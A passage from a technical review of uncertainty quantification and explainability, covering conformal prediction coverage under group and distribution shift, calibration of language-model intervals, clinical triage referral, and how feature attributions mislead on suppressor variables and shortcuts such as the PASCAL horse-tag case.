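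To see why, suppose each record contains measurements so precise that no two patients have identical records. The calibration data then include nobody with the new patient's exact record. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the drug might have a completely different effect at this one combination of values, and no amount of data from other patients could rule that out. A method that must be right even in that case has to allow for any outcome. If the supplier assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the features, coverage for each input can approach 95% as the data grow, but that assumption then belongs under item iv.

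A weaker demand is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, including groups nobody has thought of. The supplier can meet it by giving everyone a 99.5% interval. Such intervals miss 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fall in a group containing a tenth of patients, that group's error rate is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this crude one. But a 99.5% interval needs at least 199 calibration patients, and with exactly 199, the largest error sets the width for everyone.

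If a supplier names groups in advance, it can run the algorithm separately for each one, with a separate $\hat{q}$, and the proof then applies within each group. However, each group needs enough calibration cases of its own.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested this remedy on 4,591 respondents to an American survey. Their models predicted, on a five-level scale, how positive an impact each person expected from AI. For categories like these, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of an interval. With a single threshold and a 90% target, their strongest model reached 90.5% coverage overall. But averaged over random splits of the data, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered of 12 groups, defined by race and education, was 13.5 points. Separate thresholds widened the gap to 14.7 points.

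The smallest group had about 32 calibration respondents, so its coverage has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The test groups were also small, so much of the gap in any one split is probably chance. Averaged over 100 splits, group coverage under the single threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised average coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%, but a supplier who calibrates once on a few dozen people can't count on that improvement.

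### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails if new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) measured the effect of this kind of difference using airfoil data. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the test cases had the same mix of features as the calibration cases, and 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix.

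The same paper introduced a remedy that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model calibrated on scans from equal numbers of infants and adults but used in a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Each adult's error gets a weight of 95/50 = 1.9, and each infant's error gets a weight of 5/50 = 0.1. The guarantee holds again if the weights are right and the relation between features and outcomes has not changed.

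Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, 100 calibration scans in this example are equivalent to about 55 unweighted ones. This matters to a supplier who wants a proof about its own fixed calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a few cases have a weight of 21. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

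Weights can't correct for a change in the relation between features and outcomes. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied conformal prediction to pancreatic cancer samples from a different patient cohort. The target was 95%, but coverage was 84.7% with or without weights. The hospital would face a similar problem if it began to prescribe the drug at a lower dose. It would need new calibration patients and would have to wait for their outcomes.

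### Intervals from language models

A large language model asked for an estimate with a 95% interval will give an answer that looks like the output of a statistical tool. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question was what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve this. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with rough numerical estimates, where the models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time.

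Conformal prediction largely fixed this in both studies. Hobor and colleagues used each model's stated interval width as the difficulty estimate $u(x)$ and calibrated on 30% of the questions from each dataset, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so at most about 30 were available for calibration, and with so few, the largest scaled error determines the width of all the intervals. Epstein and colleagues restored coverage to 99% and improved a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width by 54%, so the gain did not come merely from widening the intervals.

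These repairs work as long as the supplier calibrates on the kind of questions people will ask and the version of the model they will use. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) reports coverage within one point of the target on all seven datasets, for a method that selects passages of text. Its calibration and test cases were random splits of the same data, so they were exchangeable by construction.

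*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only two settings for running the models. These were temperature, which controls how strongly a model concentrates probability on its most likely answers, and quantization, which sets the numerical precision of its parameters. On a hard multiple-choice test with a 90% coverage target, eight small models averaged 90.2% coverage when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

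Low temperatures caused most of the failures. Suppose calibration at a high temperature shows that including every answer with a probability of at least 5% achieves 90% coverage. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities of most answers other than the top one towards zero, so correct answers that used to get 8% may now get 1% and drop out of the set.

The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches even led to overcoverage, so a supplier can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser cautiously suggest calibrating under every permitted setting and using the largest threshold. This provably restores coverage for all of those settings but makes the prediction sets larger. Item iv of the specification therefore has to list the permitted settings, and item vi has to forbid others. An engineer who halves a model's memory use may not realise that this invalidates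 its uncertainty estimates.

Even an interval with the right coverage can be too wide to be useful. Developers often use a language model to grade the work of other models, and *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) put conformal intervals around such grades. Most methods came close to 90% coverage when grading summaries. On harder reasoning tasks, *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) found that the methods that maintained high coverage often produced intervals more than 3.8 points wide, which covers almost the entire scale from 1 to 5.

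### Sending doubtful cases to a human

The hospital could fix item iii by tying referrals to a decision. Suppose it continues the drug only for patients whose blood pressure falls by at least 10 mmHg. The software makes this decision if the whole interval lies on one side of 10, and refers the patient to a doctor if the interval includes 10. This works even if all intervals are equally wide. An automatic decision can only be wrong if the true value lies outside the interval, so the software makes a wrong decision for at most 5% of all patients. This gives the supplier a theoretical guarantee for the purpose as well as for the information.

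But this 5% is a share of all patients, including those the software refers. If the software decides only 20% of cases, up to a quarter of its decisions could be wrong. The errors could also occur mostly among the patients they would harm most.

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this second problem in a rule for lung cancer patients. A model predicted whether each patient would die within 24 months, and the rule released a patient without human review only if the conformal set contained survival alone. The target coverage was 90%, and 28 of the 123 patients in the cohort died. After the team adjusted one model to the cohort's death rate, coverage was 91% and only 42.5% of patients needed review, but the rule released 39% of the patients who died. These released patients made up about 9% of the cohort,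 so the guarantee held even though they accounted for nearly all the errors it permits.

When Li and colleagues then calibrated separately for deaths and survivals, the rule released only 1.7% of the patients who died but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. At a 90% target, the method needs at least nine deaths among the calibration patients before it can exclude death from any prediction set, and the average calibration sample of 31 patients had seven. A hospital with the same death rate would need 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths. Even with 55, the rule sent about 85% of patients to review. The cohort was small and the data retrospective, so these percentages would probably differ at other hospitals.

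Weak models often lead to heavy referral. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both possible outcomes. Those sets accurately reflect how little the data reveal, and they leave doctors to decide almost three quarters of the cases.

None of these studies measured what doctors do with the cases they receive. The best evidence that conformal sets help people is a randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Participants recruited online labelled photographs, emotions in comments, and names in sentences. Some always saw the model's three most likely labels, while others saw conformal sets with about the same coverage, whose size varied with the model's uncertainty.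 The group shown conformal sets was more accurate in all three tasks. However, those sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer options to consider. Participants answered every question themselves, so the trial did not test referral.

Better coverage for a group does not always lead to better decisions for it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports later experiments in which sets with equal coverage across groups made the outcomes of people's decisions less equal than sets with only average coverage did. Equalising set sizes worked better. More generally, Hullman and colleagues note that a set doesn't show how credible each of its members is. Two doctors with the same set can reasonably act differently, and the guarantee doesn't apply to either decision.

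The missing figure under item v therefore has to come from a trial in which doctors check the same number of predictions with and without the intervals. The trial should measure the share of seriously wrong predictions they catch. If the intervals raised that share from 60% to 75%, the trial would need about 150 serious errors in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one prediction in 20 is seriously wrong, that means 3,000 patients per arm, three times as many as the supplier used to check the coverage.

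## Feature attribution and inputs unrelated to the outcome

A hospital can check a prediction interval against the later outcome, but it has no such ground truth for a feature attribution. Attribution methods have exact formulas, and some have proofs, but several of the best known can give their highest score to an input unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues demonstrate this with an example small enough to work out the scores by hand.

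### How attribution methods compute scores

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It describes only the effect of small changes around a given case. Suppose a risk score rises by half a point for each daily cigarette up to 20 and then stays flat at 10. For a patient who smokes 30 a day, the gradient is zero, even though smoking produced the whole score.

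Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this problem. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a non-smoker or a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the change in the feature:

$$e_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

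For the smoker, the gradient is 0.5 on the first two thirds of the path and zero on the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the score is 30 × 1/3 = 10.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of a joint venture. The players are now the features, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ features in the set $F$, the score of feature $j$ is

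$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in the output when feature $j$ becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of two days given no information about the patient, four days given only a diagnosis of diabetes, two days given only an age over 80, and ten days given both. Diabetes adds two days if it comes first and eight if it comes second, so its score is 5. Age adds zero days if it comes first and six if it comes second, so its score is 3.

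A set of 20 features has about a million subsets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general. Most people therefore use SHAP, a family of approximations that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

SHAP also has to fill in missing values, because a model can only run on a complete record. The usual version takes these values from other patients, as if all features were independent. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that this routinely creates combinations that never occur in practice, such as a four-year-old who weighs 90 kg. Another version draws the missing values only from patients who resemble this patient in the known features.

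LIME, the method in the first section that lacks a target property, generates random variations of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as scores.

### What the axioms settle

Since there is no known correct score to compare against, developers have defended their methods with axioms, which are properties that any good score should supposedly have. Completeness, also called local accuracy, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. In the example above, the scores 5 and 3 add up to 8, the difference between ten days and two. Sensitivity requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output changes. It also requires a score of zero for any feature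 that the model's function does not depend on.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* restates the uniqueness theorem that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy and two further axioms, given a suitable value function and baseline. The theorem determines how to divide the total once someone has chosen a value function, but not which one to choose. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists several choices from the literature that lead to different scores for the same prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove a feature and how they estimate the result.

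Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as meaningful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct. A measuring jug reads zero when it is empty, and its readings for two portions add up, but it can't replace a scale because it measures volume rather than weight. Someone still has to decide what an attribution method should measure, even if it satisfies the axioms.

### The two-variable example

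Suppose a device has to detect epileptic seizures. Sensor 1 sits over the affected part of the brain and records the seizure signal plus electrical noise. Sensor 2 sits over a healthy part and records only noise. Because both sensors pick up interference from the same sources, their noise is correlated. In symbols,

$$X_1 = Y + N_1, \qquad X_2 = N_2,$$

where $Y$ is +1 during a seizure and −1 otherwise, with equal probability, and the noise terms follow a normal distribution. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 as one of their cases.

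A device with only sensor 1 would report a seizure whenever $X_1$ is positive. It errs when the noise, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. This happens about 13% of the time. A device with only sensor 2 could do no better than guess at random.

A device with both sensors can use the second to estimate the noise in the first. The best estimate of $N_1$ is $N_2$ times the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, or $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8/0.5} \approx 1.01$. After the device subtracts $1.01\,X_2$ from $X_1$, the variance of the remaining noise is $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$, and the error rate falls to about 3%. No classifier can do better on these data. If we scale the weights of this rule so that their squares add up to 1, the result is

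$$f(x) = 0.70\,x_1 - 0.71\,x_2 .$$

The sensor that carries no information about seizures gets a slightly larger weight. If the noise in sensor 1 had three times the standard deviation of the noise in sensor 2, and the correlation stayed the same, the weight of $X_2$ would be 2.4 times as large as that of $X_1$. A user who looks only at the highest scores would see the uninformative sensor first.

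Statisticians call an input like $X_2$ a suppressor variable, because it lets the model suppress noise in another input. How attribution methods treat such an input can be tested on a moment without a seizure when strong interference raises sensor 1 to 0.3 and sensor 2 to 1.2. Sensor 1 alone would cause a false alarm, but the combined rule gives −0.64, correctly indicating no seizure.

| Method | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
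|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | 0.21 | −0.85 |
| Shapley values with conditional expectations | −0.20 | −0.44 |

LIME's scores are approximately proportional to the gradient. The last three rows each add up to −0.64, so they satisfy completeness, but they differ even in whether sensor 1 counted for or against a seizure.

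Haufe and colleagues also give a simpler case, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ and $Y$ independent. For example, $Y$ could be a person's true weight, $X_2$ the known offset by which a bathroom scale reads too low, and $X_1$ the reading. The best model adds the two inputs and recovers $Y$ exactly, so both get a coefficient of 1. With a true weight of 70 kg and an offset of 2 kg, the scale shows 68 kg and the model outputs 70 kg. If the offset grows to 3 kg, the scale shows 67 kg and the output is still 70 kg. But if someone mistypes the offset as 3 kg while the reading stays at 68 kg, the output becomes 71 kg. The gradient of 1 with respect to the offset correctly describes the effect of the typing error, but not of a real change in the offset, which also changes the reading.

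Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to judge whether a reading is high for the patient. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. With the numbers they chose, a patient with a reading of 135 after eating 60 g of carbohydrate has about a 66% probability of diabetes. If the patient had eaten 100 g, the same reading would give a probability of 0.3%, because the breakfast is enough to explain it. Shapley values therefore give a big breakfast a negative score, which a patient could easily take as advice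 to eat more.

### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a test for attribution methods. A method passes, and has the statistical association property, if every feature to which it gives a significant non-zero score is associated with the outcome. A method can therefore pass even if it misses informative features.

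Most popular methods fail by assigning importance to $X_2$, even though it is unrelated to the outcome. Kindermans and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient-based methods reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear, and so give $X_2$ a non-zero score. They proved the same for two related techniques for neural networks, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the two-sensor example and found that integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output varies with one feature, have the same problem. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision, also failed because that change always involves both sensors.

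Whether Shapley values have the property depends on the value function. Both versions in the table fail. Wilming and colleagues also tried a value function based on $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. $X_2$ got exactly zero when they calculated it from the single two-sensor model, but not when they trained a separate model for each subset of features. In the example, a least-squares fit accounts for 56% of the variation with $X_1$ alone, none with $X_2$ alone and 78% with both, so $X_2$ gets 11 percentage points, half of the improvement from adding it to $X_1$. A specification sheet that lists only "Shapley values" is therefore not enough to tell whether the tool has the property.

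The statistical association property also conflicts with the sensitivity axiom. When an input differs from the baseline only in $X_2$, the model's output changes, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for $X_2$, while the property requires a score of zero. No method can satisfy both on this model. Integrated gradients fail the property because they were designed to satisfy the axiom.

### Why deletion tests don't catch this

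Developers often support an attribution method by showing that it is faithful, which Subhash and colleagues define as capturing the model's true decision process. They usually test this by deleting the features with high scores and measuring how much worse the model performs. They take a large drop in performance as confirmation that the scores were right.

In the two-sensor example, if the tester deletes $X_2$ by setting it to zero, the model can use only $X_1$, and its error rate rises from 3% to 13%. If the tester instead shuffles the values of $X_2$ among the cases, the model subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in $X_1$, and the error rate rises to 19%. A new model trained without $X_2$ also has an error rate of 13%. On all three tests, a method that highlights $X_2$ scores better than one that assigns it zero importance.

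The tests rank the two sensors sensibly, since deleting $X_1$ raises the error rate to 50%. But they can't show that $X_2$ carries no information about seizures. Haufe and colleagues note that some attribution methods, including Shapley values, are themselves based on deleting features. A deletion test is therefore hardly an independent check on these methods, since it can share their errors.

### Simple models have the same problem

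Using a model simple enough to read instead of an attribution method, as many people recommend, does not always prevent misinterpretation. The two-sensor model is about as simple as a model can be, but a reader who takes its two weights as a measure of how informative each sensor is will be wrong.

Generalised additive models are a popular compromise between simplicity and accuracy. They add up a separate curve for each feature, $g(\hat{y}) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, where $g$ is a fixed transformation such as the log-odds. A doctor can look at the curve for age to see how the predicted risk changes over a lifetime. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that these curves can also represent suppression. In the blood pressure example, the curve for age would slope downwards because the same reading is less worrying in an older patient.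 A doctor might wrongly conclude that the disease becomes rarer with age.

Clark and colleagues examined such a model of deaths in MIMIC-IV, a large database of American hospital records. The model used one feature that was uninformative about mortality. Another feature was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted mortality on its own, but the model did not use it alongside the others. The curves alone would not have shown these differences.

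Another weakness of additive models is that their curves are not always identifiable, meaning that different sets of curves may fit the data equally well. For example, if a dataset contained body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the model could split the effect between the two columns in any proportion without changing its predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review several types of this problem in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urge caution in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

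### The model does use the second sensor

Attribution methods can be defended as describing the model rather than seizures. The model multiplies $X_2$ by −0.71, so a score of −0.71 describes it correctly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is better in general. They compared the two main versions of Shapley values and found that one performed better on credit risk and the other on biological discovery. A lender who wants to know how the model will treat an edited application needs scores that are true to the model, while a biologist using the model to learn about a disease needs scores that are true to the data.

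This defence has merit. Suppose a hospital installs the seizure detector in a new room, where sensor 2 picks up interference from a different source. The detector still subtracts sensor 2's reading, and its error rate rises from 3% to 19%, which is higher than if it had been built without sensor 2. An engineer needs to know about this dependence, and a method that assigns $X_2$ zero attribution would hide it.

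The defence also fits Haufe's ten items quite well. Item ii requires a well-defined property, and the tool reports one exactly, namely the change in the output per unit change in one input entry when the others are held fixed. Item iii is harder to meet because it requires an argument that connects this information to the purpose, and that argument is different for each purpose.

If a developer wants to drop unneeded inputs, the high score for $X_2$ is correct, because the model depends on $X_2$ and removing it would quadruple the error rate.

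Judging whether a model is biased is harder. Suppose an aptitude test underestimates women's later job performance by five points, and a hiring model adds five points for women to correct for this. Sex plays the same role here as the offset in the bathroom scale example. An attribution method would give sex a high score, but it would give the same score if the model added the five points because past managers had favoured women without good reason. Removing sex from the inputs would bring back the test's bias in the first case and correct a bias in the second. (Whether the law allows the adjustment is a separate matter.) Haufe and colleagues conclude that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute does not show how or why the model uses it, and that finding out requires information about the data as well as the model.

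Scores that describe the model are almost useless for choosing a treatment. In both of Haufe's examples, changing $X_1$ or $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$. Passing the statistical association test wouldn't be enough to make an input a treatment target either, because $X_1$ passes it but is a consequence of the seizure.

The same high score on $X_2$ is therefore correct for the developer, ambiguous for the reviewer and misleading for a doctor choosing a treatment. A supplier who lists all three purposes under item i would need a separate argument for each under item iii.

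### Where the property is too strict

Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property necessary, but not sufficient, for the purposes they discuss. However, the property is too strict for one of these purposes, scientific discovery, which includes the search for diseases that depend on an interaction of several genes.

Suppose a disease occurs exactly when a person has one of two gene variants but not both, and each variant is present in half the population, independently of the other. Half the people with a given variant are ill, and so are half the people without it, so neither variant alone carries information about the disease. A method with the statistical association property would therefore have to give both variants an attribution of zero, even though together they determine who has the disease.

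Martin and Haufe acknowledge this limit of looking at one feature at a time. But a method that credits features for being useful in combination will also credit suppressors, because $X_2$ too has no value alone and becomes useful next to $X_1$. Their solution, cc-Shapley, adds causal knowledge. Ordinary Shapley values measure what breakfast reveals about diabetes once the glucose reading is known, whereas cc-Shapley measures what breakfast would reveal if someone had set the glucose level by intervention. That level would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, and its score is exactly zero. The benefit of knowing about breakfast counts towards the score for glucose instead.

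In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. However, cc-Shapley requires the user to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and nobody has a reliable one for most real datasets. The method also has to fit two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. With eight features, there are 128 such sets per feature, and Martin and Haufe did not test any shortcuts.

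### Repairs that need no causal graph

The oldest repair, which Haufe and several co-authors published in 2014, is called Pattern. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, $a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$. In the two-sensor example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, f) \propto \mathrm{Cov}(N_2, N_1) - 1.01\,\mathrm{Var}(N_2) = 0.506 - 0.506 = 0 ,$$

while $X_1$ gets 0.91. A model that has successfully removed the noise produces an output that no longer varies with the noise, so the suppressor's score disappears.

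This works exactly only if the model has removed the noise completely. If training had stopped at weights of 1 and −0.5, the covariance for $X_2$ would be about 0.26, and the method would no longer have the statistical association property. The nonzero covariance could still be useful, since this model's output does vary with the noise.

Pattern also fails at the task gradients are good for. It gives zero to $X_2$, which the model needs, and it can give a high score to a feature the model ignores if that feature varies with the output. A developer who used Pattern to choose which inputs to drop would drop the wrong ones.

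PatternGAM, from Clark and colleagues, extends the idea to additive models. It uses the covariance between each feature's curve and the model's total output, and rescales the curves by refitting them one at a time. A curve that only cancels noise becomes flat.

PatternLocal, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, works with any model. It begins with the linear approximation that LIME or a similar method has fitted around a case. It then collects training examples from the neighbourhood of that case and calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output there:

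$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\Pi}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\Pi}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the output of the linear approximation, $\Pi$ gives nearby examples more weight, and $\lambda$ stabilises the result when there are few of them.

Gjølbye and colleagues present a proof that PatternLocal gives a suppressor a score of zero in a three-variable example where the other two variables interact like the two genes. Each of those two variables is unrelated to the outcome on its own, but PatternLocal correctly gives both non-zero scores, so even this repair does not strictly have the statistical association property.

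The proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, and the scores are again proportional to LIME's, including the suppressor's score. Under item iv, a supplier would have to state the size of the neighbourhood. The method also needs access to representative training data, with enough examples near each case. It assumes that a feature means the same thing in every example, which is reasonable for brain scans in a standard position but not for holiday photos.

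### Tests on data with known answers

Researchers mostly test these repairs on artificial images. The benchmark in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) consists of images of Tetris-like shapes half hidden by random noise. In the easiest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In another, both shapes appear and the class depends on whether they have the same or opposite brightness. In the hardest, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that make up the shapes.

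The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing creates suppressors, because a background pixel then shares noise with nearby pixels of the shape, and a model can use the background pixel to remove that noise from the shape.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested seven attribution methods and two edge filters on this benchmark, using models that were at least 90% accurate. They measured error as how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the true shape. PatternLocal clearly beat all the others when the class depended on relative brightness and when the shapes moved over independent noise. When the shapes moved over smoothed noise, it still beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better. Edge filters trace sharp lines in an image without access to the model, so they can't be explaining it.

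Before the final test, the team tuned each method's settings on separate images by comparing its scores with the known answers. PatternLocal has four such settings, including the size of the neighbourhood, while LIME has one and several other methods have none. A hospital with real scans has no known answers to use for tuning, so these results are best read as what PatternLocal can achieve under ideal conditions.

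The second test used real brain scans with artificial lesions. The figures below are average errors, where lower is better.

| Method | All regions counted | Only regions with scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 |

When all regions were counted, PatternLocal did worse than every other method except LIME. It came first when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the highest scores, which they consider more realistic because people look mainly at the brightest areas. They may be right, but a supplier who reports such a figure under item v should set the cut-off before seeing the results. Even with the cut-off, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining score fell outside the lesions, partly because it scored whole patches of the image, which don't line up with the lesions.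 The figure for integrated gradients was 54%, though it varied enormously from scan to scan.

Clark and colleagues report significant improvements for PatternGAM on the Tetris benchmark. They do not count missed pixels against a method, because a model may rely on only part of a shape. Their measure therefore detects false alarms well but is poorly suited to a scientist worried about missing relevant inputs.

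The success of the edge filters suggests that some methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in a picture. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this with photos of cats and dogs, some of which had a watermark. One group of models learned from photos in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. A second group learned from photos in which the watermark was equally common in both classes, and a third from photos without it. When the researchers showed all the models watermarked photos, the five attribution methods they tested highlighted the watermark every time.

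For the third group, the scores may well be true to the models, because the watermark did affect their output. These models had about a 90% chance of ranking a random photo of one animal correctly against a random photo of the other, and watermarks in the test photos lowered this to about 84%. But an engineer who sees the watermark highlighted can't tell whether the model learned to rely on it or has never seen one before. A model that relies on the watermark needs new training data, while one that has never seen a watermark may only need photos without them.

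## Heat maps meant to help people catch a faulty model

A heat map is a feature attribution drawn over an image, with the highest-scoring pixels in bright colours. Developers recommend heat maps for rejecting or correcting a model, the second purpose on Haufe's list, and especially for finding shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that appears with the right answer in the training images but has no real connection to the task, like the printed mark on the cancer ward's scans in the earlier example.

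A heat map serves this purpose only if it highlights the shortcut and somebody then notices the shortcut, recognises it as a fault and refuses to use the model.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known success. It examines two classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The heat maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels. They highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but for the older model they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs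 had such a tag.

When the team then cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older model's confidence that they showed a horse fell sharply, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the facial expressions of the people who asked the questions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

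The heat map pointed the team to the tag, which they had no reason to suspect, but the proof came from other evidence. A high score alone could have meant that the model used the corner to cancel noise, as the seizure detector did with its second sensor. The team needed the dataset to show that tags appeared with horses, and the edited pictures to show that the tag could change the answer. The first model's maps also looked odd compared with those of a second model that ignored the corner.

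The neural network also relied on a shortcut, which was to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photographs. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this. They found it only when they used SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps. Experts had therefore found one shortcut by eye but missed another, and nobody knows how many more they missed. Measuring how often people catch faults requires models whose faults the experimenter already knows.

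### Planting shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built a faulty model. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted 97% of empty backgrounds into the matching class, so it had learned to classify by background.

One test compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. Every method scored at least 0.78 on a second standard, but this standard was lenient because it weighted the ideal map by the method's own scores for the empty background. Most of the maps showed the fault to some extent.

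The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Across the three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the shortcut.

Most testers of the faulty model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended the model anyway, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than models with other faults. When a model had learned from wrong labels, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1, and people mostly cited its predictions as the reason. All the testers saw heat maps, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated the models without them.

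### When nobody has named the shortcut

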